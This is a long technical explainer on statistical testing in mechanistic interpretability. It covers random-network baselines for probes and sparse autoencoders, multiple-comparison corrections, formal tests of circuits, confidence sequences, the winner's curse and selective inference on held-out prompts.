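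Outperforming networks with random blocks doesn't show that the trained blocks add geographical information, because random blocks degrade the geometry already present in the embeddings. A trained model that merely preserved that geometry would have an R² of 0.45 at the last layer, easily above the random networks' 0.38. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore needs a last-layer R² above 0.45 to support its conclusion that the model eventually encodes space beyond the geometry in its embeddings. Since training also produced the embeddings, testing whether the model as a whole learned geography would require randomising them too.

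*World Properties without World Models* (2026) supports the view that much of the geographic information is in the words themselves. Static embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector, also predict the coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. With separate vectors for places that share a name, they match Pythia-2.8B, a much larger model than the one in the experiment above. Where language models do better, the study finds that the improvement is mostly in placing locations in the right country, not at the right point within it.

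Random networks can do surprisingly well outside language too. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a pretrained model of electrical brain recordings had an AUROC of 0.793 on one dataset, and three randomly initialised copies averaged 0.691. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random copies had about two-thirds of the pretrained model's advantage over guessing. They all scored between 0.687 and 0.696, so the gap of 0.102 is unlikely to be due to one unusual initialisation. However, with only three random networks, the P-value can't go below 1/4.

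All these tests vary the weights and keep the examples fixed, so a trained network might beat every random one on these 1,000 sentences but not on another 1,000. The researcher can see how much the gap depends on the choice of sentences by resampling them, using the activations she already has.

### Searching over layers

Testing every layer brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible P-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. BERT and Pythia-160M each have 12 layers, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. No layer could meet that threshold, so the part-of-speech result for BERT's middle layers would fail the correction even if the effect is real. A researcher would need at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass.

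The maximum statistic solves this problem as it did for latents. The researcher compares the trained network's best score over the 12 layers with the best score of each random network. A test at the 0.05 level therefore needs only 19 random networks, and 100 allow a P-value as low as 0.0099.

However, the raw score can be a poor statistic to maximise. In the geography task, the random networks have an R² of 0.45 at the embeddings and only 0.38 at the last layer. If the search includes the embeddings, every network's best score is at least 0.45. A trained last layer with an R² of 0.44 would then go unnoticed, even though it is far above the random networks at the same layer.

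It is better to standardise the scores first, by subtracting the networks' mean score at each layer and dividing by their standard deviation, and then take each network's largest standardised score. The researcher should calculate the means and standard deviations from all 101 networks, including the trained one, so that the procedure treats them all alike. She also has to leave out the embeddings, because their score is the same in every network and so its standard deviation is zero.

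Searching over training checkpoints raises the same difficulty. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 shuffles at each of 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, so the smallest possible P-value at each checkpoint is 1/21, or 0.048. This is just below the 0.05 threshold for one test, but a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests would require 0.0016. The study therefore uses its shuffles as a check for confounds.

Each random network needs its own SAE, so latent 8905 in the trained network has no counterpart in a random one. The researcher therefore has to repeat the entire scan on each random network and compare the largest z from each with the largest z from the trained network. If a latent that fires on "awful" has a z of 6.5 in the trained network and similar latents appear in the random ones, it will not stand out.

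### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise for every token, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

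They then took 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, a large language model read texts that activated it and wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. The language model then used that explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a set of examples activated the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control was close to chance. At the smallest model sizes, the trained models had a larger advantage over the randomised ones.

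The control shows that a random network scores well only if each word has a consistent vector. This suggests that the scores are high because many of the network's latents respond to a single word, and an explanation such as "the word *papers*" is easy to write and check. The examples that Heap and colleagues print include latents for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks".

An SAE can find such latents after random layers because multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. Suppose each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z does not, so an SAE can still look for a few active directions. Small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers may even make the activations sparser, but don't establish whether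 preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in real transformers.

Heap and colleagues measured how specific each latent is by the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but stayed lower and did not rise with depth in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. The average score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

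Commenters in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, made similar points about the first version of the study. One blamed the scoring method, since single-token latents are the easiest to explain. Another pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had compared an SAE with one trained on a random one-layer model. The SAE trained on the random model also had many single-word latents, but Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the others.

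The outcome also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A latent that detects a rare word with a specific meaning, such as "serendipitous", already looks like it represents a concept. A chess concept such as a fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from a single token.

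Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* as a reason not to rely on plausible explanations alone. They instead measure whether a latent reappears after retraining the SAE from a new random start. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. The latents that reappeared in nearly every run accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Removing the latents that hardly ever reappeared made little difference, and the explanations of these latents more often described surface details such as fragments of words.

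*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained network and randomises parts of the SAE instead. In its best-known comparison, the partly randomised SAE nearly matches an ordinary one, with explanation scores of 0.87 and 0.90 respectively. But the SAE that comes closest overall is constrained only to keep its directions at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so training can determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length. When the random directions were fixed, the share of variance the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

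The SAE with fixed random directions did match an ordinary one in one test, which picked the single best latent for a concept. Both had an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity setting. Even an SAE with random directions probably picks up real information from the trained network's activations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest instead that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for an accuracy that high. With 4,096 labelled examples, the best of their 73,728 latents would rarely exceed a correlation of 0.08 by chance, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.54 for a latent that is active half the time. The result would therefore pass a test that shuffles the labels, but it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary SAE.

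Null comparisons take much more compute for SAEs than for probes. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE. At that rate, training an SAE on one layer of each of nineteen random networks would take about 228 hours. A probing study needs only a forward pass through each random network and some new probes.

### When the information comes from the input

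If a probe can pick out nouns at layer 3, then layer 3 encodes which words are nouns, even if random layers would also preserve that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and warns against concluding that the layers which failed its part-of-speech test contain no part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available in the embeddings. It argues that the quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds to a matched random one. Heap and colleagues similarly allow that a random network performs a simple computation and that an SAE may describe it correctly.

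Whether the added amount is the right quantity depends on the claim. A company that wants to flag angry messages from a model's activations needs a probe that works on new messages. It doesn't matter whether the signal comes from training or from the words, so shuffled labels are a suitable null. A researcher who claims that training taught the model to represent anger needs random networks as well.

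The accuracy that training adds can also understate what a model has learned. If random networks reach 95% accuracy because a few words reveal the answer, training can add at most five points, however different the trained model's representation is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests trying a target that a linear probe can't read from the tokens. For sentiment, a researcher could use pairs such as "the film was good, not bad" and "the film was bad, not good". Both sentences contain the same words, so their averaged embeddings are identical and a probe on them can't exceed 50% accuracy. Blocks with random weights may still encode some word order, and the random networks would show how much of the trained model's accuracy this explains.

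## Testing a circuit that was found by search

A multiple-testing correction works for a scan of latents or layers because the researcher knows how many candidates there are. But there are far more possible circuits than anyone could list. Researchers usually judge the circuit they find by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated.

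### Measuring faithfulness

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, is given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw number the model assigns to a token before converting it to a probability.

Researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (which process each token separately), and its edges carry each node's output to later nodes. A circuit is a subset of these edges. The receiving node still needs an input in place of each missing edge, so researchers supply zeros, an average over many prompts, or the activation from a corrupted prompt with different names.

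If s(M) and s(C) are the scores of the model and the circuit on the same prompt, one measure of faithfulness is

F = average of (s(M) − s(C))²

so a lower value means a more faithful circuit. A prompt on which the model favours "Mary" by 3.5 and the circuit favours her by 3.0 contributes 0.25. Other studies turn the scale round or compare the full output distributions, so a high number is good in some papers and bad in others.

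### Too many candidates to list

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Any subset of them could be a circuit, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ candidates, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. A Bonferroni correction would require a P-value below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which no feasible number of shuffles could produce. A search over edges has many more candidates.

Search methods therefore look at only a tiny fraction of the subsets. ACDC, the best-known method, goes through the edges and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. This search is greedy because each decision depends on the earlier ones and the method never revisits them. A conditional inference tree is greedy too, but it runs a corrected test before every split, whereas ACDC compares each change with a threshold that the researcher sets.

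Testing the heads separately would not work well either. If two heads do the same job and one is enough, ablating only one changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant, although ablating both would destroy the behaviour. CTree also misses variables that matter only in combination.

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from, so a permutation test has nothing obvious to shuffle. There are no labels whose link to the activations shuffling could break.

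### Five tests for a finished circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents the first suite of formal tests for circuits. The tests, three of which are strict, take the circuit as given and check whether it has the properties a circuit should have.

If a circuit is equivalent to the full model, the two should be about equally likely to get the higher score on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher between 40% and 60% of the time.

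The independence test checks that the remaining network's score is unrelated to the full model's score once the circuit is removed. It shuffles one set of scores against the other and uses a statistic that can detect nonlinear relationships.

The **minimality** test checks whether every edge in the circuit matters. To measure how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. An edge of the real circuit counts as unnecessary if they can reject the hypothesis that its removal has a larger effect than 90% of these random removals. They apply the Bonferroni correction, so the threshold for each of the m edges tested is 0.05/m.

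The other two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size.

**Sufficiency.** The circuit should be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits.

**Partial necessity.** Removing the circuit should do more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits.

Two of the six circuits tested came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. The other four, including the IOI circuit, came from trained transformers. The induction circuit repeats a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The percentages show how often each circuit scored higher than its model.

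| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beats random circuits with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model's edges |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model's edges |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model's edges |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear | 30% of the model's edges |

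The docstring entry is unclear because the circuit passes the minimality test in the paper's main text but fails it in an appendix, where fewer than half of its edges are distinguishable from random ones.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit can fail even when it is very close to the model. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, and one that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing one of the strict tests can also be misleading, because a circuit passes when the test fails to reject, and a test with low statistical power rarely rejects. The induction data consist of only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

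The minimality test is the closest of the five to CTree, since it has a fixed list of candidates and corrects for its length. But here the correction makes it easier for the circuit to pass. The null hypothesis is that the edge matters, so a stricter threshold makes it harder to show that an edge is unnecessary, and larger circuits get stricter thresholds. This effect is small with 10,000 random removals. Without a correction, an edge counts as unnecessary if its effect exceeds those of fewer than about 89.5% of the random removals. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, the correction lowers this to 88.8%. The choice of 90% as the standard has far more influence on the result.

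Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without much loss of faithfulness.

In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed the test. Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This happened when the ablated activations were replaced with activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. The paper concludes that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by.

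### Beating random circuits

The sufficiency test is the most relevant to a circuit found by search, and many studies use some version of it. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, checks that a random subgraph of the same size is unfaithful and takes this as evidence that the particular edges matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on five language models, and all 75 resulting circuits beat 100 random sets of edges.

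With 100 random circuits and a standard of 90%, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them for the result to be significant at 0.05. That sounds demanding, but almost any search can manage it. Suppose a researcher draws 22 random circuits and keeps the most faithful. The probability that this one is above the 90th percentile of random circuits is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

She would need to draw 58 circuits to have the same 90% chance of beating 96 out of 100 new random circuits. Her circuit would usually pass, even though it would have no structure beyond what a random draw contains by chance. ACDC tests every edge in the model and keeps those that matter to the output, so it would be surprising if the circuit it finds did not beat random ones.

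Random circuits are also a weak baseline. One version of the greater-than circuit has 235 edges. If we delete a random 10% of a model's edges, the probability that all 235 survive is 0.9²³⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. So even a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges almost certainly lacks some that the behaviour depends on. This helps explain why a small circuit can outperform random ones many times its size.

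The test is still valid. If the researcher runs it on prompts not used in the search, the circuit is fixed before the test, and a significant result correctly shows that it is more faithful than most random circuits. On the prompts she used for the search, some of its advantage may come from fitting those prompts. But even on fresh prompts, the test doesn't rule out that the same search would find an equally faithful circuit in a network without the mechanism. The sufficiency test compares the best result of a search with circuits drawn at random, whereas a latent had to be compared with the best result of each shuffled scan.

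### Rerunning the search

The counterpart of the maxT method for circuits reruns the whole search on null networks, built in one of the ways described in the previous section, and records the faithfulness of the best circuit from each. The formula for the P-value is the same. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out this procedure for any interpretability method and suggests fidelity to the model's behaviour as the statistic for circuits. It describes the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing practice. The paper's own experiments cover only probes.

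Searching nineteen null networks is computationally manageable. A recent comparison of search methods limited each search to 30 minutes, and at that limit the nineteen searches would take nine and a half hours.

Choosing the statistic is the harder problem. A network with random weights does not perform the IOI task, so its logit difference is small on every prompt. Almost any circuit within it will also have a small logit difference, so the squared gap between the two will be tiny, and the formula for F would count the circuit as faithful. Dividing by the size of the network's own behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because that size is close to zero. The comparison makes most sense with null networks that show a behaviour of similar size but lack the proposed mechanism, and those are hard to build.

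One alternative is to keep the trained network and search for a circuit that explains an arbitrary behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of two unrelated tokens. Saha Roy used a similar control, with random letters, for single heads. If the search finds a circuit for the arbitrary behaviour that is as small and faithful as the one for IOI, then we learn little about IOI from finding a circuit for it.

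*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, tested four models by deleting the edges of the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and searching what remained of each model. The best circuits from the second search had a faithfulness near zero, so the search does not find a faithful circuit in every network it is given. But the test favours the original circuit, because the first search had already picked out the edges with the largest effects, leaving the second search without them. The study notes that a backup mechanism could exist in a larger set of edges or show up on different data.

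### Confidence intervals for circuit scores

A researcher may have a more modest aim, which is to know how accurate a circuit's score is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, begins by writing the score as an average over a stated population:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is a prompt, I is an intervention such as restoring a set of heads, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The researcher has to specify the distributions that the prompts and interventions come from, because changing either distribution changes the claim.

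For circuits, the paper uses a score called recovery. It runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the activations of the circuit's heads from the clean prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns:

Y = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −0.5 on the corrupted one and 3.3 after patching, recovery is 3.8/4, or 0.95. Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1.

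An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. In practice she may look at the result after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when it looks good. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each prompt, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value, so she can stop whenever she likes. The simplest version gives the nth interval an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), and these allowances add up to the total error allowed, δ. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 2,000 prompts the margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for an ordinary interval from the same bound.

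Both of those margins allow for the most the scores could vary. A version based on the mathematics of betting adapts to the variation in the data, and it gave a margin of about 0.005 for circuits of various sizes on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The last two columns show how many prompts this version needed to establish a recovery of at least 0.90 or 0.95 with 95% confidence.

| Heads in circuit | Recovery | Prompts for 0.90 | Prompts for 0.95 |
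|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The simpler version needed 1,875 prompts to establish 0.90 for the 13-head circuit.

These estimates are precise, but they do little to distinguish the circuits, because three heads recover nearly as much as thirteen. The three are name movers, which copy the right name to the output, and their clean activations already reflect the output of the earlier heads that determined which name to copy. A recovery of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that three heads are enough to solve the task.

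Each interval also assumes that the researcher chose the circuit before seeing the data. If she scores K circuits and reports the best, the paper recommends giving each circuit's interval an error allowance of δ/K, which is the Bonferroni correction.

### How many prompts a search needs

With 2¹⁴⁴ candidates, dividing δ by K looks hopeless, but the arithmetic turns out to be kind. For a number of prompts fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of ε for all K candidates at once if

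n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

K appears only inside the logarithm. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the numbers are as follows.

| Candidates | K | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit chosen in advance | 1 | 738 |
| Each of 144 heads by itself | 144 | 1,732 |
| Every circuit of up to 13 heads | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 9,060 |
| Every subset of the 144 heads | 2.2 × 10⁴³ | about 20,700 |

Each additional head doubles the number of subsets but adds only 139 prompts to the number required. With 20,700 independent prompts, there is a 95% chance that the measured score of every possible set of heads is within 0.05 of its true value. The researcher doesn't have to score every set, and the guarantee holds however she searches, because it covers any set she could end up choosing. A template can generate 20,700 IOI prompts in seconds, but the guarantee then applies only to prompts from that template.

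She can get the same margin with even fewer test prompts, 738, if she searches on one set and scores only the final circuit on a fresh set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows this design, extracting circuits from 1,000 prompts and measuring accuracy on 200 others. By the same bound, its margin for one circuit is about 0.096.

Splitting the data matters more for circuits made of edges. With 10,000 edges, covering every subset would take about 1.4 million prompts, but scoring one finished circuit would still take only 738.

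Picking the best of several good circuits takes more data than checking that one of them is good. The recoveries in the IOI table range from 0.959 to 0.972. To guarantee that errors could not reverse that 0.013 gap, the margin of error would have to be 0.0065, and it would take about 1.2 million prompts for that margin to hold for every subset of heads. The betting method would need far fewer prompts when the scores vary as little as they did here.

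A researcher can therefore usually solve the problem of sampling error by running more prompts. But even with perfect measurement, more than one circuit can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran each possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 different circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, there were about 536 ways to read the neurons of each of these circuits as logic gates.

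A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Toy networks may have more spare capacity for their task than a language model. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, but they never found a network with exactly one circuit and one interpretation.

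*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) eliminates sampling error by using neural network verification software to prove that a circuit in a small vision model behaves as required over a whole continuous range of inputs. Some of its guarantees concern minimality, which means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Two different circuits can both be minimal, though. For example, if a circuit needs one of two interchangeable heads, either head could complete it.

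Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in language models when they ran ACDC three times for each type of input on a task that only requires copying an earlier sequence. The runs selected different edges, but the circuits did the same job. In four of the five models, the edges common to most input types recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) discouraged repeated searches from reusing the same edges and found circuits that overlapped even less but performed similarly.

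### Recovering circuits that are already known

Another way to judge a search is to run it on a behaviour whose circuit is already known. *MechRL* treats recovering published circuits as a sign that a result is genuine, since people found those circuits without using its reward.

This check has a statistical advantage over faithfulness because the published circuit was fixed before the search began. The overlap therefore has a simple null distribution, however many subsets the search considered. Suppose the published circuit and the search result each contain 13 of the 144 heads. A random choice of 13 heads would share about 1.2 with the published circuit on average, and five or more only about 0.2% of the time. Random choice is again a weak baseline, though, because if both methods favour heads in late layers, which write directly to the output, they will overlap for that reason alone.

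A search can also fail this check and still score well. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ran six search methods on the IOI task. One method, CD-T, produced a circuit with the maximum ablation faithfulness of 1.00 that shared no heads with the published circuit. Twelve of its fifteen components were MLP blocks, so it had at most three heads, and it is not very surprising that none of them matched. Still, a reader could not have told from the faithfulness score that the circuit differed so much from the published one.

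The most detailed study of this problem appeared in October 2026. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used four tasks with published circuits and ten from InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial models with known internal computations. They ran four search methods 30 times on each task and made every circuit the same size as the known one. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts. On another 100, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. (For greater-than, they counted correct answers instead.)

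On all ten InterpBench tasks, circuits from the EAP-IG method agreed with the model, on average, at least as often as the known circuit did. In one task, the known circuit agreed on 97.8% of answers and all 30 EAP-IG circuits agreed on 100%. The 30 were all different, so at most one could be the known circuit, and agreement with the model could not have identified it. The known circuits in this study include every outgoing edge of each node they use. Many of those edges may do nothing, so the EAP-IG circuits may still contain the edges that matter.

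Geng and colleagues also compared pairs of circuits to see whether the one that agrees with the model more often also scores higher on faithfulness. On the four tasks with published circuits, it scored lower in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. They call this misranking and argue that better search can't fix it, because the search may find a better circuit and then discard it for its lower score.

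Some of this misranking may be noise. The circuits ranked higher on faithfulness agreed with the model only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often on average, and each measurement used 100 prompts. If two circuits give different results on 4 of those prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2 points. Two equally good circuits would therefore differ in measured agreement by chance, and the one ranked higher on faithfulness would have the lower agreement about half the time.

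Noise can't explain the largest failures. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits by swapping edges in the published greater-than circuit, and replaced missing activations with zeros when scoring faithfulness. The score was higher for the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. However, they measured agreement using activations from other prompts, so the two rankings also differ in the intervention they use. When both used activations from other prompts, the rate was 4.4% and the average loss was 1.2 points.

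Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, and some circuits happen to be less disrupted by this change. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the missing signals from the intact model. In 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration made faithfulness rank the better circuit first on both sets.

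This supports their explanation, but the figure of 96 comes from a search. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair and counted the pair if one set succeeded. Confirming each success on separate prompts guards against sampling error, but it doesn't show how easily a restoration can reverse any ranking, right or wrong. The natural comparison is to make the same 50 attempts on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly and count how many of those rankings reverse.

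## Estimating an effect after the feature has been selected

The faithfulness score of a circuit found by a search and the correlation of a latent found by a scan both tend to be too favourable on the data used to find them. This bias is called the winner's curse. A multiple-testing correction doesn't remove it, because the correction adjusts the P-value and leaves the correlation unchanged.

If all 32,768 latents are independent and unrelated to sentiment, the largest z score will typically be about 4.3 in absolute value. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.07 if there are 4,096 prompts, or 0.25 if there are 300. The true correlation is zero, so the entire reported effect comes from the search.

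The winner's curse also inflates the measured correlations of latents that do track sentiment, and a stricter threshold inflates them more. Suppose a latent's true correlation is 0.06. With 4,096 prompts, its z score averages 3.84, so it passes the corrected threshold of 4.80 only 17% of the time, when noise has pushed its score up. In those scans, its measured correlation averages 0.083, nearly 40% too high. At the uncorrected threshold of 1.96, it would pass 97% of the time, and its measured correlation in those scans would average 0.061. A latent with a true correlation of 0.10 passes the corrected threshold 95% of the time and then averages 0.102, so the bias mostly affects latents near the threshold.

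Ordinary confidence intervals fail in the same way. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated sets of candidates, picked the one with the highest score and computed a standard 90% interval for its true value. When there was no signal, the interval contained that value in fewer than 1% of datasets. This rose to 78% with a moderate signal and 89% with a strong one, because a strong candidate wins nearly every time and chance has little effect on the choice.

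The size of the error also depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the true value of the selected candidate from the true value of the best candidate. Suppose a scan reports a correlation of 0.10 for a latent whose true correlation is 0.07, while the best latent in the SAE has a true correlation of 0.08. The reported score is 0.03 too high for the selected latent, which is the error that matters to a researcher describing that latent. It is only 0.02 too high for the best latent, which is the error that matters to a benchmark that scores an SAE by its best latent. The two errors differ by 0.01 because the scan didn't select the best latent.

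### Error rates for a hypothesis chosen from the data

One way to account for the search is to widen all 32,768 intervals until they are all correct at once with 95% probability. Latent A, which fires on 260 favourable prompts and 140 unfavourable ones, has a z of 6.3 and a correlation of 0.098. Its ordinary interval is 0.068 to 0.129, and its Bonferroni interval is 0.023 to 0.173.

The wider interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time over all possible scans, but it can do so less often among scans that select the wrong candidate. In a second simulation, Neufeld, Perry and Witten gave one candidate a true value of 4 and all the others a true value of 0. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal level of 90% covered the winner's true value in 98% of datasets. When the wrong candidate won, the Bonferroni intervals covered its true value only 81% of the time, and ordinary intervals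 never did.

Selective inference asks for a guarantee that holds within those cases. A test controls the selective type I error rate if

Pr(P ≤ α | H₀ was selected for testing) ≤ α

whenever H₀ is true. Imagine repeating the sentiment scan many times on new prompts and keeping only the repetitions in which one particular unrelated latent comes top. The family-wise error rate counts mistakes over all the repetitions, while the selective rate counts them over the ones we kept. If other latents track sentiment strongly, the unrelated latent can come top only with an enormous z score, and a corrected test will then almost always call it significant. The family-wise rate stays low because this rarely happens, but the selective rate for that latent is close to 1.

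Statisticians disagree about which guarantee to demand. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that the choice depends on the question. A claim about drug A, made because drug A won a trial, needs the conditional guarantee, but a claim about how well winning drugs do in general may not. A paper that describes a particular latent by its number makes a claim like the one about drug A.

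### Selecting on one set of prompts and estimating on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. An ordinary estimate and confidence interval from the second set are then valid, because that set was not used to choose the latent. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) points out that the selection step can then use any method that is independent of the second set. The researcher can rank latents by correlation, read the sentences that activate them, or follow a hunch.

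Some SAE studies already select latents on one set of data and evaluate them on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose their latents and ran all interventions and estimates on a separate set of 1,755. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of particle-physics events, picks the most informative latents on a discovery set and scores them on held-out events.

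Dividing an existing dataset reduces power, though. Suppose one latent tracks sentiment, with a true correlation of 0.075, and the other latents are unrelated to sentiment. A researcher who tests all 32,768 latents on the full 4,096 prompts finds that latent half the time. If she instead picks the 20 best latents using half the prompts and tests them on the other half, correcting for 20 tests, she finds it about 31% of the time. The rate is lower because the latent has to reach the shortlist and then pass a second test, each time with only 2,048 prompts.

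So it is better, where possible, to search all the existing prompts with a corrected test and then collect new ones for the estimate. Another 4,096 prompts would give a margin of about ±0.03. Many interpretability tasks use templates that supply both the prompt and its label, so a new set takes almost no effort to produce. Enkhbayar describes validating features on other datasets as expensive and often infeasible, which is fair when people have to label every example.

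Held-out prompts are not fully independent of the prompts used to select a feature if both sets come from the same templates. In the earlier example, there are 64 templates with 64 prompts each, and every prompt from a template has the same label. If the latents respond only to the template, the best of 32,768 latents unrelated to the label will typically reach a correlation of about 0.5 with it by chance. A random split of the prompts puts about 32 from every template in each half, so the held-out half reproduces that 0.5 almost exactly. If the researcher instead assigns each template entirely to one half, the held-out correlation averages zero, which is correct for a latent unrelated to the label.

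Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, saw a similar failure in simulations. They put alternate observations in each half, so when neighbouring observations were correlated, the two halves were too. Data splitting kept the error rate to 5% when observations were independent, but not when they were correlated, when the rate rose above 5%. Researchers should therefore split the data by the same unit they shuffle, whether that is a template, a source sentence or, with medical records, a patient.

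**Repeated use.** A held-out set also stops being held out once its results guide the search. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated latents on it, one after another, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass at the 0.05 level. Changing the prompt filter or how tokens are averaged after a disappointing result has a similar effect, but these extra attempts are harder to count.

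*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls access to the held-out set. The researcher submits a quantity measured on the training data. If the held-out value is close, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set, so an unrestricted search that proposes mostly bad ones would soon make it unusable. For a latent scan, it is easier to fix the shortlist, look at the held-out results once, and correct for the length of the list. If the shortlist fails, the researcher needs new prompts to test another.

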